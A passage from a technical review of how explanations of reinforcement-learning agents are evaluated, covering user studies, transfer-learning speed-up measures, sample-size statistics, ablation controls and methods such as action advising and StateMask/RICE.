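The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Across all the groups, reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), but the evidence for an effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also noticed a real flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. As in the earlier case, nobody had asked about the flaw, but these participants had no expertise in AI.

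Better descriptions of the agent did not reliably come with better predictions of its actions. Participants had to predict what the agent would attack before seeing each explanation, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of those three, a participant without explanations reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

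Huber and colleagues tested whether the choice of moments shown to people matters more than the saliency maps drawn over them. Their 133 participants watched short video summaries of three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. Half saw moments picked at random from the agent's play, and the other half saw important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids near-duplicates. Some participants in each half also saw saliency maps. All participants had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, describe its strategy, and choose the better player from each pair of agents. Two of the researchers set the scoring before the study began, and an independent person classified the written descriptions.

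| Summary | Score for naming the important objects | Correct choices of the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People were much better at identifying the important objects when they saw selected moments rather than random ones. Without saliency maps, selected moments also helped them choose the better agent, while people who saw random moments did little better than chance. The saliency maps had no statistically significant effect on either task, though weak evidence suggested that they improved the written descriptions when people saw selected moments (p = 0.088).

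One problem was that viewers did not know how to read the maps. A map that was bright in many places meant the agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

Visual displays can also raise people's trust. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) tested an interface that lets users ask an agent why it acts as it does. They found that it promoted trust and understanding better than written explanations did. The interface takes its answers from a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy, so greater trust would be a mistake where the tree and the agent differ.

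### Stricter ways of looking

Researchers have often judged explanations only by how they look. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% included some quantitative test, and 22% included a user study. The share relying on examples alone was falling, but the share with user studies stayed around 20%, close to the share in Saulières's later survey.

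Quantitative tests can also end up measuring only plausibility. Among the papers that used such tests, 73 measured just one property of their explanations, often how well the explanations agreed with people's prior beliefs. User studies can have the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who object that these studies favour simple explanations that match users' expectations over ones that describe the network more accurately.

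The best reason to keep inspecting explanations is that a metric only measures what its designer thought to measure. No standard score would have revealed that the MsPacman agents ignored ghosts or that the strategy agent overestimated the danger of hitting its friends. Inspection can be made much less likely to mislead without losing this advantage.

One improvement is to write down what a good explanation should contain before seeing any. On the board with the wall, a judge could list the five most important decisions and then count how many the sender's list covers. The sender's actual list has one entry at the wall, "B, up", and one for the turn above it, "C, right". The judge would have to decide beforehand whether a single entry adequately covers all four squares beside the wall, which is debatable.

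Another safeguard is to choose at random which finished explanations to show. The moments within each explanation should not be random, since Huber and colleagues' participants learned less from random moments because most moments in a game are uninformative. A researcher could let an algorithm pick the key decisions and then draw at random from the lists of all 12 senders, good and bad. The bad senders' lists should be included because, as Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) report in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, viewers who saw only good moments or only bad moments of an agent's play could form false expectations of how well it would perform.

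Finally, the judges should not know where an explanation came from. An experimenter could mix Blakeman and Mareschal's 12 lists for one grid world with 12 decoys of the same length, made from the same trials but with randomly placed memories. With the rewards and red highlighting removed, a judge would mark each list as real or fake. Someone who guessed every time would get 18 or more of the 24 right only about 1% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the real lists look different. If careful judges scored around 12, the stars would look sensible because of the successful trial, and the memories that CTDL had moved into place over 1,000 episodes would have added nothing that a viewer could see.

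## Measuring how much faster the receiving agent learns

A speed-up experiment evaluates an explanation by comparing the learning curves of agents that receive it with those of agents that don't, rather than by asking a person to judge it. The curves can differ at the start, in the middle or at the end, so the result can depend on which part the experimenter measures.

### Five measures that can disagree

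Researchers in transfer learning, which studies how experience of one task can help an agent learn another, faced this measurement problem long before it arose for explanations. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five measures. Let W_k be the average return in episode k for receivers with the explanation, N_k the average return for those without it, and K the last episode. For either group's learning curve, T(θ) is the first episode in which the curve reaches a chosen return θ.

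- Initial gain: W₁ − N₁
- Speed-up to a threshold: T_N(θ) − T_W(θ)
- Gain in total reward: ΣW_k − ΣN_k
- Ratio of areas: (ΣW_k − ΣN_k) / ΣN_k
- Final gain: W_K − N_K

Suppose returns in a task range from 0 to 1 and every group trains for 1,000 episodes. Without an explanation, the average return rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.80 at episode 800, then stays level. With explanation A, it starts at 0.50, reaches 0.70 at episode 100, then stops improving. With explanation B, it starts at 0 and rises to 0.90 at episode 360.

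| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gain | 0.50 | 0 |
| Speed-up to a return of 0.60 | 550 episodes | 360 episodes |
| Speed-up to a return of 0.80 | never gets there | 480 episodes |
| Gain in total reward after 500 episodes | 215 | 163 |
| Gain in total reward after 1,000 episodes | 210 | 258 |
| Ratio of areas after 1,000 episodes | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Final gain | −0.10 | 0.10 |

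Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 reverses the ranking of A and B, and so does running the experiment past episode 760, when B's total reward overtakes A's. Either ranking can be right, depending on the learner. A would be the better choice for one that gets only a hundred episodes, and B for one that will keep using its final policy for years.

Taylor and Stone find a drawback in every measure and recommend reporting several. The initial gain doesn't measure learning, so a list that determines most of the receiver's moves can score well even if the receiver never learns. To measure final performance, the experimenter must know when a curve has stopped rising. The ratio of areas changes if the task's designer adds a constant to the rewards. With 1 added to every return in the example, A's ratio falls from 0.44 to 0.14, although the receivers behave as before.

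In a grid world with step penalties, the ratio can have the wrong sign. If unaided receivers collect −5,000 in total and receivers with an explanation collect −1,000, the formula gives −0.80 even though the explained receivers did better. A single episode in which the agent wanders for the full 1,000 steps earns about −50, which cancels 100 perfect episodes at 0.50 each, so total reward mostly reflects how long the agents wandered at the beginning. The limit on episode length therefore affects the result. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running such experiments, show that shorter limits in mountain car made one algorithm look better on average and much less variable.

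Counting experience in episodes also hides differences in how many steps agents take. If an unaided agent reaches a 1,000-step limit in each of its first 20 episodes, it has taken 20,000 steps. A receiver whose list leads it to the goal in 20 steps each time has taken only 400, so the unaided agent has had fifty times as much experience over the same number of episodes. For this reason, Patterson and colleagues advise plotting performance against steps.

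### The 2022 results

Blakeman and Mareschal used the senders' training curves as the baseline. In each of the two grid worlds, they compared the 12 senders with 12 new CTDL agents that received the best sender's list, taken after its 1,000 episodes of training. In both worlds, these new agents solved the task in about 250 episodes. Other groups received lists from earlier in the sender's training or random subsets of its memories.

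The paper doesn't specify what return counts as solving the task, or state in words how long the unaided agents took, so a reader has to estimate the speed-up from the plotted curves. Each curve is an average over 12 agents, and it can reach its top later than almost all of them do. For example, if 11 receivers switch to the best route at episode 100 and the twelfth switches at episode 250, the average curve doesn't reach its top until episode 250. Individual receivers may therefore have learned a good deal faster than the average curve suggests.

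In mountain car, the car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top of the hill and a penalty for the force it uses. Blakeman and Mareschal chose the sender with the highest reward in its final training episode out of 50. They ran it on 20 test episodes to produce 20 lists, then gave each of 50 new agents one of these lists at random.

The receivers with a list earned more on average than those without, and far more in the first episode. Over the first 50 episodes, their average reward also rose faster, even compared with the best unaided agent. The unaided agents' average rose early and later fell, while the average with explanations stayed fairly level. But the best agent in each group ended with about the same reward. Blakeman and Mareschal conclude that an explanation makes a receiver more likely to find a policy that some agent has already found, but doesn't lead it to a better one.

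In earlier work with the same task, Blakeman and Mareschal noticed that a car that fails to find the goal soon enough learns to stay still, because moving reduces its reward. A group of agents can therefore split into cars that climb the hill and cars that stay still, which may explain why the averages differ so much when the best agents do not. In an invented example, 30 of 50 unaided cars earn 90 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 54. If 45 of 50 cars with a list earn 90 and the rest earn 0, the average is 81. The best car earns 90 in both groups, and no successful car has become any better. This matches the reported pattern, and in such a case much of the apparent improvement in learning is a higher success rate. The best reward also has little room to rise, since no car can earn more than 100.

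The steadier curve is harder to credit to better learning, because the receivers' entries never change.

Blakeman and Mareschal also gave the lists to mountain car agents that use Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard algorithm. Again, the average reward was higher with an explanation and the learned behaviour appeared more robust. They conclude that the method works whatever algorithm the receiver uses. The result does show that a receiver can benefit without a map of its own, but it is weak evidence for the general claim because it covers only one more algorithm on one task. That algorithm is also similar to the sender's, since the mountain car version of CTDL is A2C with a map attached.

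### Counting the sender's training

The receivers' curves start at episode 1 and leave out the training needed to produce the list. Taylor and Stone distinguish two ways of accounting for this earlier training. One adds it to the learner's time, and the other counts only the time spent on the new task. The 2022 comparison uses the second, as do most of the transfer methods they surveyed.

The difference is large. Suppose an unaided agent needs 600 episodes to solve a grid world, which is an invented figure, and a receiver needs 250, as reported. For a group of 12 receivers, the saving per receiver depends on what the experimenter counts:

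| Training counted as a cost | Net saving per receiver |
|---|---|
| None | 350 episodes |
| The chosen sender's 1,000 episodes | 267 episodes |
| All 12 senders' 12,000 episodes | −650 episodes |

Training one sender and one receiver takes 1,250 episodes, 650 more than an unaided agent needs. It takes three receivers to save more episodes than the chosen sender's training used, and 35 to save more than the training of all 12 senders used. Even if unaided agents needed all 1,000 episodes to solve the task, 12 receivers would save only 9,000 episodes in total, 3,000 fewer than the 12 senders used.

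Whether to count the senders' training depends on the claim. Someone who already has a trained agent and wants to pass on its knowledge can reasonably ignore the training it took. So can an experimenter who compares two explanations of the same sender, since both rely on the same training. But anyone who claims that explanations reduce the total training needed has to count all the senders, including the ones whose lists nobody used. Blakeman and Mareschal needed those 12 agents as a baseline anyway, so it would be unfair to attribute all of their training to the explanation, although picking the best list did require training them.

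### The best sender and the average baseline

The choice of sender also affects the size of the gain. The list came from the best agent in the population, while the baseline curve averages the whole population, including its failures. The receivers would therefore show some advantage even if the list only made them copy the best agent.

Suppose the final returns of unaided agents follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 12 such agents will on average be 0.16 above the mean (1.63 standard deviations), and the best of 50 will be about 0.22 above it (2.25 standard deviations). A receiver that only copied the best sender's route would show this gain over the baseline. Real returns often have a ceiling, which makes the gain smaller, or a cluster of failures, which can make it larger.

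Blakeman and Mareschal acknowledge this, writing that the receivers benefit from the exploration of the whole population and that a list from the worst sender would have drawn them towards a poor policy. Their mountain car results give some evidence that selection doesn't explain all of the benefit, because the receivers' average reward rose faster at first than the reward of the best unaided agent. However, the unaided agent that earned the most may not have been the one that learned fastest.

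Picking the best agent is also unreliable. In mountain car, the sender was chosen on the basis of one episode with a random starting point, so a lucky start could have decided the choice. Patterson and colleagues call the general problem maximization bias: the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that agent is, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Testing on fresh runs removes this bias, and the 2022 design does this for the receivers, which were all new agents. The comparison of the best agent in each group is still subject to the bias, although equal group sizes at least make the comparison fair.

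Scoring by maxima has misled researchers before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined two algorithms, DER and CURL, on 26 Atari games. CURL's published scores were higher than DER's, but CURL's developers had used a scoring procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

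A fairer comparison would take a list from every sender, good or bad, and give each list to one new receiver. The average gain would then measure how much a typical sender's list helps. Researchers could separately report the benefit of picking the best sender, using that sender's own performance as the baseline.

### Random moves in the first 200 episodes

All the grid-world agents explored by taking random actions, with a probability that fell linearly from 1 at the start to 0.1 at episode 200 and then stayed there. If the receivers followed the same schedule and random actions could override the list, even a receiver that knew the whole route from the start would have performed poorly in the early episodes.

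An agent that always prefers the right action follows the ten-step route over the wall exactly with probability (1 − 0.75ε)¹⁰, where ε is the chance of a random action and a random action is right one time in four. At episode 100, ε is 0.55 and this probability is about 0.5%. From episode 200 onwards, it is about 46%. The agent can still reach the goal after a wrong turn, but the detours and the bad squares lower its return.

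Blakeman and Mareschal don't say whether the list or the random actions took priority. If the random actions did, solving the task in about 250 episodes is close to the fastest result the schedule would allow. A much better list might also have needed more than 200 episodes, so the measurement would have shown little difference between the two. If the list took priority, the comparison has another problem, because the receivers would have avoided much of the random wandering that the unaided agents had to do. Pausing training every ten episodes or so to test each agent without random actions would separate what it had learned from what the schedule made it do.

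### How many receivers are enough

The 2022 paper doesn't report confidence intervals or statistical tests, and neither does the shorter workshop version, *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memories* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022). The longer paper calls the grid-world gain "significant", but its captions describe only group averages and best agents. Blakeman and Mareschal's earlier paper did show one standard deviation as shading around its average curves.

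A standard calculation gives the number of receivers needed in each group:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between receivers and Δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, applies the calculation to training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 16 runs in each group, a gain of 0.03 takes 44, and a gain of 0.02 takes about 99.

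Suppose the time to solve a grid world varies between receivers with a standard deviation of 100 episodes. An experiment with groups of 12 can then reliably detect a speed-up of about 114 episodes, and one with groups of 50 can detect about 56. If the list really saved several hundred episodes, 12 receivers per group were enough to show that it helped, but they would be too few to rank two lists that differ by 50 episodes.

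The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, and in reinforcement learning they often don't. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents with two common algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs for each combination. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve. The others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task that required swinging up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. The usual band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include these runs, and no single agent's learning curve matched the average curve.

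Small groups of runs are most misleading when failures are rare. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. An experimenter who did ten runs would see none of these failures about 60% of the time, and would then report a high average with a narrow interval. The chance of seeing none is 54% with 12 runs and about 8% with 50. If an explanation occasionally traps a receiver, a study as small as the grid-world one could easily miss it.

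Recommendations for the number of runs differ accordingly. Patterson and colleagues consider five almost always too few and warn that even 30 can be insufficient. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten for *CRAX*, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, after finding that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly afterwards. Ten is sensible when every run takes 500 million steps, although ten runs can miss a rare kind of failure. Grid worlds need so little compute that there is little reason to stop at 12.

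### Reporting the uncertainty

To find ways to draw more reliable conclusions from few runs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from the results. When they summarised performance by the median score across games, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect even a 25% improvement, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It requires far fewer runs because a few extreme scores have little effect on it.

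They use the bootstrap to show the uncertainty. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. The stratified version draws separately within each game so that every game keeps its weight. With 26 games, the intervals were good at ten runs per game but too narrow at three.

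The interquartile mean is a poor choice for mountain car. In the invented group where 45 cars earn 90 and five earn 0, it is 90 because it excludes all five failures, while the ordinary mean is 81. Patterson and colleagues also object to using it on a single task, because it can remove the failures a reader needs to know about. They think it is most useful across many tasks, where it stops a few trivial or impossible ones from dominating the result.

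The bootstrap is also less reliable when a single task has few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Colas and colleagues in which the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, with fewer than ten runs. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, came closer to the intended rate but still exceeded it.

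For a task that agents either solve or fail, the share of successes is easier to interpret than an average reward. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant of its method 50 times and gives Wilson intervals, which suit proportions, for the chance that a new run will succeed. Even when all 50 runs succeed, the interval extends down to 92.9%. In the invented mountain car groups, 30 successes out of 50 give an interval of 46% to 72%, and 45 out of 50 give 79% to 96%, so the difference would be convincing. Twelve successes out of 12 would only show that the true rate is probably above 76%.

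The success rate also accounts for receivers that never reach the threshold. They have no time to record, and leaving them out would make learning from a bad explanation look faster than it was. The experimenter can report the share of receivers that reached the threshold and give the median time with the failures counted as slower than all the others. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest drawing every run faintly and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With only 12 receivers, the plot could show every run without highlighting any.

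Pairing runs can make the comparison more precise without adding runs. The experimenter gives the same random numbers to two receivers, one with the explanation and one without, then analyses the difference within each pair. In mountain car, both receivers could face the same sequence of starting positions, so an unlucky sequence would hurt both and its effect would largely cancel out. Patterson and colleagues advise keeping separate streams of random numbers for the agent and the environment, because otherwise an agent that draws more numbers will also change the task it faces.

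*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten pairs to estimate s, the standard deviation of the differences. The number of pairs needed is then about 7.85 s²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest speed-up worth detecting. If s is 120 episodes and Δ is 50, the experiment needs 46 pairs.

None of these methods would make up for having only one sender. In each grid world, all 12 receivers in the main comparison got the same list. In mountain car there were 20 lists, but they all came from one agent. An interval calculated from these receivers would show how much receivers differ when they use that sender's explanations. It would not show how much explanations differ from one sender to the next, which a reader needs to know before using the method on another agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that more runs can narrow the uncertainty around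 the wrong population.

Suppose speed-ups vary with a standard deviation of 60 episodes between senders and another 60 between receivers of the same list. If 12 receivers all get the list of one randomly chosen sender, the standard error of the method's estimated average speed-up is √(60² + 60²/12), or about 62 episodes. If each receiver instead gets a list from a different sender, the standard error falls to √(60²/12 + 60²/12), or about 24. The second design needs no extra training, since Blakeman and Mareschal had already extracted all 12 lists for each board.

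## Finding out which part of the gain comes from the explanation

A list of key decisions gives a receiver ready-made actions and value estimates, makes exploration easier, and passes on the skill of the best sender in the receiver's group. Almost any fragment of a successful run would help in much the same ways. The list is an explanation because it contains the decisions that matter most, so the question is how much selecting those decisions adds to the gain.

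Blakeman and Mareschal discuss most of these causes but do not measure them separately. However, the mountain car receivers already had a large lead in their first episode. They had hardly had time to learn anything, so most of that lead probably came from actions they took straight from the list.

### Random subsets of the sender's memories

To test the pruning step, Blakeman and Mareschal gave another group of receivers a random subset of the memories the sender had used on its test trial, equal in length to the pruned list. In both grid worlds, these receivers learned slightly more slowly than those with the pruned list and levelled off slightly lower, but they still learned much faster than agents with no list. In mountain car, the receivers with the random subset did substantially worse than those with the pruned list.

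In the grid worlds, then, most of the gain came from a good sender's actions and values, which both lists contained, and careful selection added little. This is not surprising on a small board. In the earlier example, the trial used only four memories, and pruning kept A, B and C. If a random subset takes three of the four, one draw in four reproduces the pruned list exactly, and every other draw shares two of its three entries.

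Those other draws contain D, at column 8, row 7, with the action "right". The sender correctly took that action one square to the left of the goal. But if a receiver steps up from that square instead, it comes within D's range, and D's action takes it past the goal to the right-hand edge of the board. There it keeps trying to move right until time runs out, unless a random action frees it. Pruning prevents this by removing D.

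Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that pruning matters more in mountain car because the state space is larger and continuous, so a few random memories cannot cover it. Another possible reason is that pruning pairs each memory with the action the sender took when it was closest to that memory, while a random sample may pair it with an action from another moment. The car passes the same positions repeatedly while pushing in opposite directions, so an action from the wrong moment could push it the wrong way. Testing a group with random memories, each paired with the action from the closest moment, would show which reason is right.

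The paper also describes the random draw in two ways, as coming from the memories used on the test trial (in the results section) and from the sender's whole map (in the discussion). The first is more likely, because the trial records actions only for the memories it uses. A draw from the whole map could include places that the trained sender never visits, which would make the random list much easier to beat.

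The mountain car result is still the paper's best evidence that the content of the list matters. But it doesn't show that the entries left after pruning are the key decisions, because pruning selects entries by closeness, not importance.

### Lists from a half-trained sender

In each grid world, Blakeman and Mareschal also took lists from the best sender after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 training episodes and gave each list to a new group of 12 receivers. Later lists were generally more useful. Receivers with earlier lists also learned quickly at first but typically levelled off at a lower reward.

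An accurate list of decisions from the half-trained sender that goes through the wall helps a receiver at first and limits it later. A receiver that follows the list earns −0.50 in the first episode, almost 50 points more than a new agent that wanders until time runs out. But because the entries never change, the receiver keeps walking through the wall and never reaches the 0.50 that an unaided agent eventually earns.

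A faithful account of a poor agent can therefore score badly because it is faithful. The route-planning program's list, which doesn't depend on the sender, would score a full point higher. To judge the explanation apart from the sender's skill, an experimenter could compare the receivers with the sender as it was when it produced the list. If the sender earns −0.50 and the receivers earn −5, the list has failed to pass on some of the sender's behaviour. If both earn −0.50, the list may have passed on that behaviour, but the receivers might also have matched the sender's score by different routes.

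Blakeman and Mareschal conclude that explanations from novices can stop a receiver from finding a better solution. But the rule for using the list may be as responsible for this as the list's content. Withdrawing the novices' lists halfway through training would test this. If the receivers then reached the level of unaided agents, even a novice's list would be a good way to start training.

### Five missing controls

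The 2022 experiment varied which memories went into the list and when the sender produced it, but it did not vary what each entry contained or remove the list at the end. Five further comparisons would do much to separate the causes of the gain.

| What the receivers get | If they do as well as with the full list | If they do much worse |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions, no values | The actions are enough | The values matter |
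| States and values, no actions | The values are enough | The actions matter |
| The same states and values, with wrong actions | Receivers can correct bad actions, and the values or states help them | The actions have to be right |
| An equally long sample of raw steps from the sender's trial | The map and the pruning add nothing to a short demonstration | The choice of entries matters |
| The full list in training, but not at test | The receivers have learned the task | The list was still choosing actions for them |

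The first two rows are most useful when the experiment also includes a group that gets the full list and a group that gets no list. Suppose agents need 600 episodes with no list, 300 with actions only, 500 with values only and 250 with both. The values save 100 episodes on their own, but only 50 once the receiver has the actions. Neither number is the true contribution of the values, because the two kinds of help overlap. Reporting the results for all four groups is therefore better than dividing the gain into percentages.

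Wrong actions in the list would almost certainly do harm under the 2022 rule, because receivers have to follow them. That result would confirm that the list controls behaviour, which is already fairly clear. The comparison is more informative if receivers can gradually stop following entries that lead to poor rewards.

The raw demonstration tests the selection of key decisions most directly, but the result depends on which steps it contains. For example, if it contains steps 2, 5 and 8 of the good route, a receiver at column 3, row 1 would be closest to step 2 and would follow that step's action, moving right into the wall. The experimenter would need to average the results over many samples of steps, just as the random-subset test needs a new random subset for every receiver.

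Removing the list at test takes the least work of the five because it needs no extra training. The experimenter only has to switch the list off after the last episode and run each receiver a few more times.

### Advice that comes with a reason

Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to give one receiver an action and another receiver the same action with a reason. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this design. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues whose earlier method finds important moments.) They first fit a decision tree to the sender's network. Each piece of advice is an action and the path through the tree that leads to it, and the receiver adds each path to its own tree.

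At every step, the receiver checks whether its own tree covers the current state. If so, it usually does what the tree recommends. If not, the sender may offer new advice if some of a fixed budget remains and a rule selects the state for advice. Guo and colleagues tried four rules: advising at every state, at regular intervals, at important states, and at important states where the receiver is about to make a mistake. In all other cases the receiver follows its own policy. It relies on stored advice less as training goes on, so it can eventually outperform the sender.

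A single path can give the same advice for many squares. On the board with the wall, a state-action pair such as "at column 3, row 1, go up" applies to one square. A path that tests whether the column is 3 or higher and the row is below 5 applies to 32 squares, and going up is a good move on all of them.

The experiments used three environments:

| Environment | Episodes of training | Pieces of advice |
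|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 10,000 | 10 |
| Half Field Offense, simulated football with two attackers | 2,000 | 300 |
| Urban Search and Rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can treat victims | 16,000 | 100,000 |

Guo and colleagues averaged the main comparisons over five runs, or three in the larger, 14-room version of the rescue task. Receivers that got paths generally reached the sender's level faster than receivers that got bare actions under the same four rules. The gain was slight in Half Field Offense, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the task is simple enough for bare advice to work well. The small budget was effective in Pacman because every game starts from the same position, so the same advice applies repeatedly.

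The budgets also serve as an unintended removal test. When the sender's advice ran out, rewards dropped sharply for nearly every method, with or without paths, so part of what had looked like learning was the effect of the advice. Receivers with paths tended to recover faster, although they could still consult their stored trees.

Guo and colleagues also compared their method with Learning to Teach, in which the sender learns when to give advice. In the 14-room rescue task, receivers with explanations needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the sender's level, while those in Learning to Teach needed nearly 12,000. The second figure comes from a single run, because Learning to Teach takes about 100 times as long to compute. The two methods also differ in more than the explanation, so we can't attribute the halving to the paths alone.

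Comparing the method with paths to three methods that store and reuse advice without reasons should isolate the effect of the explanation. Two of the three eventually reached the best performance in Pacman and the 14-room task, but took significantly longer than the method with paths. The third did worst because it discards advice that doesn't immediately raise the receiver's value estimates, and clearing rubble brings no reward until the medic has healed someone.

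But these three methods reuse advice only when exactly the same state comes up again. The receiver with paths therefore differs from them both in having the sender's reasons and in being able to reuse advice in new states. Any method of generalising might have produced the same gain. A better control would let the receiver fit its own decision tree to the bare state–action pairs. If it then learned as fast, the sender's reasons would be unnecessary. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier method that would have served this purpose, in which the receiver learns to imitate the sender's advice, but they did not compare against it.

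The purpose of an explanation is arguably to tell the receiver when advice applies. The experiment would still need to show that the sender's account of when it applies is better than one the receiver could work out alone.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. Receivers trained with explanations in a four-room building without rubble, then moved to one with rubble and no sender. One version checked its stored paths. Where there was rubble, it ignored advice that didn't take rubble into account and tried an exploratory action instead. The other version kept using its tree as before. Both had the same stored advice, but only the first used the reasons to decide when to distrust it. The first version earned more at the start and learned faster under three of the four rules. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra exploration, which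 could be tested by adding a third version that ignored the same amount of advice at random.

### Explanations that an agent learns to predict

If an agent never receives an explanation as input, it cannot take its actions directly from the explanation. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to predict explanations in words while learning a task by reinforcement. The task was to pick the odd one out of four objects, for example the only green one when the objects also varied in texture, position, and shape or size. Some explanations described the object in front of the agent, and others came after the choice and gave the features that made it right or wrong. The agent predicted each explanation as an extra output, and training corrected its predictions. There were no explanations at test.

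| Task | Correct with explanations in training | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out in a flat grid | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out in a three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Learning by experiment which feature counts, easy version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Learning by experiment which feature counts, hard version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among the four objects gives 25%. The first row averages five runs for each condition, and the other rows average three or four. In the last two tasks, the agent had three trials in which it could change one feature of an object and see whether this earned a reward, then a final trial that tested what it had found out.

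The controls are unusually thorough. Random sentences unrelated to the objects in the room gave no benefit, so the gain didn't come simply from having something extra to predict. Sentences that described the right room but didn't depend on what the agent was doing slowed learning in the basic task and led to no learning in the experimenting tasks. Agents that had to reconstruct the whole image, a much richer signal, still failed without explanations. Explanations given as inputs didn't help, and they did harm when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because it could copy the sentence without learning what the sentence was about.

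In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, explanations made no difference when only position and colour could matter, the two features that agents learned most easily anyway. They also cite a pilot study by Tulli and colleagues that found no benefit from verbal explanations in a simple symbolic task. A null result on an easy task may therefore be weak evidence about the explanation.

Another experiment found an effect that a learning curve could miss entirely. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so attending to any one of these was enough. At test, a different object was unique in each respect. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. When the explanations during training mentioned only one feature, agents chose by that feature in 96% of cases for colour, 88% for shape and 86% for texture.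 The rewards were the same in every condition, so these differences came from the explanations alone.

These results show that a receiver can learn from an explanation and retain what it learned, but not that one agent's account of its behaviour would help another. The program that runs the environment generated the sentences, and it had access to the right answer. There was no sending agent whose behaviour the explanations could describe faithfully, and a sentence that gives the deciding feature works much like an extra label on the training data.

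### Retraining an agent from its own critical states

When an explanation is given back to the agent it describes, the gain can't come from the sender being more skilful than the receiver. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds an agent's critical states by training a second network, the mask. At each step, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. It learns to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the agent's total reward close to normal, and the steps it leaves alone count as critical. In Pong, the mask can randomise the agent's moves while the ball is flying away, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

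In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a simpler version of the mask to retrain agents that have stopped improving. In a quarter or a half of the training episodes, they run the agent, find the most critical state of the run, reset the simulator to that state and let the agent continue. The other episodes start normally. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The explanation is used only to choose starting states and gives the agent no actions or values.

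Resetting can affect learning even when no explanation chooses the reset state. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies agents that return to the start at random moments but keep everything they have learned. In a grid world, these resets cut short long stretches of wandering, so the agent can reach rewards more often. RICE therefore needs to be compared with resets to states that no explanation selected. Cheng and colleagues make this comparison with a baseline that picks a random state from the agent's run and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

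Cheng and colleagues tested four simulated robots and four applications. The table shows what percentage of the full method's improvement over the original agent two simpler methods each achieved, calculated from the average rewards reported in their paper.

| Task | Ordinary further training | RICE with random states |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 95% | 94% |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 92% | 94% |
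| Reacher, a robot arm | 88% | 86% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 76% | 86% |
| Altering malware to test a detector | 47% | 42% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 26% | 33% |
| Driving | 46% | 21% |
| Defending a computer network | 2% | worse than the original agent |

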